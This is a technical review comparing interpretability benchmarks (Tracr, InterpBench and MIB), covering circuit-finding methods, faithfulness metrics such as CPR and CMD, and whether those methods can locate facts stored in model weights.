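*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates short programs into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions match what a transformer can do. An elementwise instruction changes the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. A "select" and an "aggregate" instruction together act as an attention head. "Select" determines which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" averages the values there.

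One of their examples computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line gives 1 for every x and 0 for anything else. The second lets each position read from itself and all earlier positions, and the third averages the ones and zeros at those positions.

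Tracr turns the program into a graph, lists the values that each variable can take, and translates each instruction into an attention or feed-forward block. It then assigns the blocks to layers and fills in the weights. Every variable gets its own entries in the running vector. Here the vector has 14 entries: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for frac_prevs. On the input "x a c x", the compiled model works like this:

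| Layer | Operation | Values written |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | none | – |
| Feed-forward 1 | computes is_x | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention 2 | averages is_x over the positions so far | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Feed-forward 2 | none | – |

Two of the layers are idle because Tracr's transformers alternate attention and feed-forward layers, always starting with attention, but this program has to start with a feed-forward step.

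Researchers can check a method's results against the program. A method that picks feed-forward 1 and attention 1 has found one of the two working components, missed the other (attention 2) and added a wrong one. Researchers can also check the connections between components, called edges. If the input and output count as nodes, the model has six nodes and 15 possible edges from an earlier node to a later one. The program uses four of them: from the input to feed-forward 1, from feed-forward 1 to attention 2, from the input to attention 2 (which needs the positions), and from attention 2 to the output. If a method gives every edge a score, researchers can use the ROC AUC from the LACUNA section. For example, if three of the four circuit edges rank first and the fourth ranks below five of the 11 unused edges, the circuit edge ranks higher in 39 of the 44 pairs of a circuit edge and an unused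 edge, for an AUC of 0.89.

Compiled models are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own part of the residual stream, so a method could do well on them by exploiting this structure. Lindner and colleagues describe such tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

They also tried to make the models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the running vector into fewer entries. The model above worked about as well with 6 entries as with 14. A compressed sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. It seems to have stored each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled version used a separate entry for each possible position. Compression made the model more realistic, but the program no longer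 described it exactly.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, start from the other end. They train ordinary small transformers and use the training objective to make them follow a chosen circuit. The collection has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. They assign each step of the program to one attention head or feed-forward layer, leave some heads without a role, and train with three penalties:

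1. They run the program and the network on one input, but replace the value of one step with its value on a second input. The penalty grows if the two outputs differ.
2. They make the same kind of replacement in a component with no role. The penalty grows if the network no longer gives the correct answer to the first input.
3. They run the network normally and penalize wrong answers.

In the example above, suppose the first input is "x a c x" and the second is "a a c x". Replacing is_x with its values from the second input, 0, 0, 0, 1, changes the program's output to 0, 0, 0, 1/4. The network has to give the same output when we make the same replacement in the layer that should compute is_x.

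Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the circuit affected the answers of models trained with an earlier method, which lacked the second penalty. They trained their 16 main models with this penalty until both kinds of replacement gave the required output in every validation case. In the one example they plot, the weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained model.

The circuit is exact only when a component's value is replaced with its value from another input. A component with no role can still add a constant to the running vector, and this replacement leaves the constant unchanged. Setting the component to zero removes the constant and can change the answer. Gupta and colleagues found such effects and concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true".

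They used the 16 models to compare five methods by AUC over edges. ACDC tests edges by intervention and drops those with little effect on the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the same effect from gradients:

effect of the edge from u to v ≈ (aᵤ − a′ᵤ) · ∂m/∂aᵥ

Here aᵤ is the output of component u, a′ᵤ is its output on a contrasting input, aᵥ is the input to v, and m measures the preference for the right answer. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs. Like Hard Concrete, Subnetwork Probing learns a mask, which can cover either nodes or edges.

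ACDC did best overall, and only EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. ACDC clearly beat node masks (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier work on hand-analyzed circuits had found the two about equally good. Plain EAP did poorly, possibly because training to 100% had left the models with very small gradients. A gradient method might therefore fail here because of how the test models were made, which weakens the suggestion by Gupta and colleagues that a method that fails here will also fail in large language models.

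*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counts the edge errors made by EAP, EAP-IG and a new method, CircuitLasso, on 16 InterpBench cases. Missed edges made up about 72%, 75% and 81% of the errors, respectively. EAP-IG missed 1.65 edges per case and CircuitLasso missed 1.90. All three methods therefore tend to return part of the circuit and add few edges that don't belong.

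The ground-truth circuit is less certain for edges than for nodes, because the training penalties replace a component's whole output and constrain single edges only indirectly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that keeping only the listed edges can leave out important contributions. To reproduce the models' behavior, they kept every outgoing edge of each circuit node. Some edges counted as spurious may therefore carry real information.

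The more completely researchers know a mechanism, the less the model resembles one trained on ordinary text. Researchers know the purpose of every weight in a Tracr model, but a compiler set those weights, and they look little like learned ones. In an InterpBench model, researchers know which components matter but not how the weights inside them work, and each model is tiny and performs a single task. In a pretrained language model, they don't know which components matter or how the weights inside them work.

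### Faithfulness in place of an answer key

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, mostly test methods on pretrained models. Their four tasks are:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI):** complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- **Arithmetic:** add or subtract numbers of up to two digits.
- **Multiple choice:** answer questions about an object's color that the prompt has just stated.
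- **ARC:** answer grade-school science questions.

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, and a six-layer transformer trained on IOI with the InterpBench procedure. Only this last model has a known circuit. For the others, the benchmark relies on faithfulness, which measures how well the named part reproduces the whole model's behavior:

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

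N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its values on a contrasting prompt, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced in this way. The measure m is the gap between the scores of the two candidate answers. If m is 3 for N, −3 for ∅ and 1.5 for C, then f = (1.5 − (−3))/(3 − (−3)) = 0.75. f can exceed 1 if the circuit omits components that push the model away from the right answer.

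Mueller and colleagues compute f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarize the resulting curve with two metrics, CPR and CMD. CPR is the area under the curve, so a circuit that overshoots the model scores higher. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so overshooting counts as an error and the best score is 0.

Small circuits hardly affect either score, because sizes from 50% to 100% of the edges cover half the axis. If a method's circuits failed completely (f = 0) at every size up to 2% and matched the model perfectly at larger sizes, its CMD would be 0.034, about the same as that of several leading methods on GPT-2.

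The first of MIB's two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. These are some of the results for IOI:

| Method | Known circuit, AUC | GPT-2, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average values as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| UGS (learned mask) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
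| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Mueller and colleagues name EAP-IG-inputs as the best method on average for the faithfulness metrics CMD and CPR. On the known circuit, its AUC ties for sixth among ten methods with that of information flow routes, which compares vectors without intervening on the model and has a much worse CMD. Exact edge patching, which measures the effect of each edge instead of estimating it, has the best CMD on GPT-2 and the worst AUC. CMD and AUC were measured on different models, so their rankings need not agree, and one small circuit isn't enough to rank the methods. Random scores should give an AUC near 0.5 but gave 0.44, so gaps of a few hundredths probably mean little. Even so, the AUC results, the only ones checked against a known circuit, don't support the ranking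 by faithfulness.

Later entries have not added to that column. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report eight new circuit methods from three teams, none with a score on the known circuit. The best CPR on GPT-2 was 2.43, for a method that averages the scores of four others. On the same private test set, Mueller and colleagues had measured 1.89 for EAP-IG-inputs and 2.39 for exact edge patching. (The shared task's own table gives these baselines as 1.85 and 2.30, which are the values for the public test set.)

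### Looking for a variable instead of a circuit

MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents one step of a proposed algorithm, such as carrying the one in addition. The tester runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the supposed carry feature with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the feature does represent the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

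Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the hidden vector from examples of such replacements, generally did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden vector into many rarely active parts, were no better than the vector's own entries. For addition, results were at chance in Gemma and weak in Llama. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may not have a carry variable. The algorithm is a hypothesis about the model, so a poor result may mean that the method failed or that the hypothesis is wrong.

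This track also uses RAVEL, a dataset of cities' countries, continents and languages, whose contents are closest to the facts used in editing research. In Gemma, replacing the country feature had the required effect in 57% of cases with DAS, averaged over layers, and in 53% with selected entries of the hidden vector. These results concern the model's internal states as it reads a prompt, and don't show which weights supplied the country.

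### Whether faithfulness prefers the better circuit

Several papers from 2026 still compare methods by faithfulness. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CPR and CMD comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG. The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) shows for two newer methods, JunTALearner and MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot. The sums of 1 − CMD were 9.1 for JunTALearner and 1.0 for MAttr, so their average CMDs were about 0.24 and 0.92. MAttr's average is worse than the CMD of 0.75 that a circuit with no effect at any size up to 50% would get.

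Geng and colleagues tested faithfulness as a metric, defining it as the similarity between a circuit's output distribution and the full model's. They took ten InterpBench circuits and four that researchers had worked out by hand in pretrained models, and made altered versions of the same size by swapping some components or edges. For each pair of circuits, they compared faithfulness with how often each circuit's answers matched the full model's on new prompts.

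Faithfulness rarely ranked the known InterpBench circuits incorrectly when the replacement values came from other prompts. It ranked the worse circuit higher in at most 9.3% of the pairs that included the known circuit, and the average loss in agreement with the model never exceeded 0.34 percentage points. Replacing values with zeros gave much worse results. On one task, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of these pairs, and that circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average. Zeros also remove the constants that these models learned to rely on, so the failure is partly due to how they were trained. But zeros caused errors in pretrained models too, at a rate of 55.6% on a year-comparison task.

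Circuits from actual search methods were harder to rank. On the four pretrained tasks, the worse of two equally large circuits scored better on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, even when the replaced signals took their values from other prompts. Geng and colleagues attribute such errors to the replaced signals, which change the conditions under which the circuit operates. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 errors, though they had selected those cases. Their standard of comparison also measures behavior with replaced signals, so it can show that one circuit reproduces the answers better, but not that the full model uses that circuit.

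### What the scores imply for stored facts

A good score on a known circuit shows that a method can trace how a small network processes its input. In IOI, the model only has to select a name that is already in the prompt, but "Seattle" is not in the prompt about the Space Needle, so the model must supply it from its weights. A method could trace the selection of a name perfectly and still fail to distinguish the layer that supplies "Seattle" from the layers that pass it on.

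The known circuits are also too coarse for testing many editing and unlearning methods. InterpBench treats a feed-forward layer as one component, so even a perfect method would identify only the layer, not specific neurons within it. In INJ, the planted sentence is in particular neurons of many layers, so identifying the layers would be of little use.

The methods also rank differently in INJ and InterpBench. In INJ, learned masks came first, well ahead of integrated gradients in most settings. In InterpBench, node masks did clearly worse than ACDC, while EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, was among the best. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the methods differ in detail and score different units, but a method's success at finding a circuit is no reason to expect it to find a stored sentence.

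Tracr could narrow the gap because it already compiles some instructions into feed-forward layers that work as lookup tables. A program could include a table that maps landmarks to cities and a later step that moves the answer to the end of the prompt. Researchers would then know which neurons hold the fact and which components only pass it on. Using the InterpBench procedure to train a network to follow that program would make the test more realistic, but researchers would know only which layer holds the table, not which neurons.
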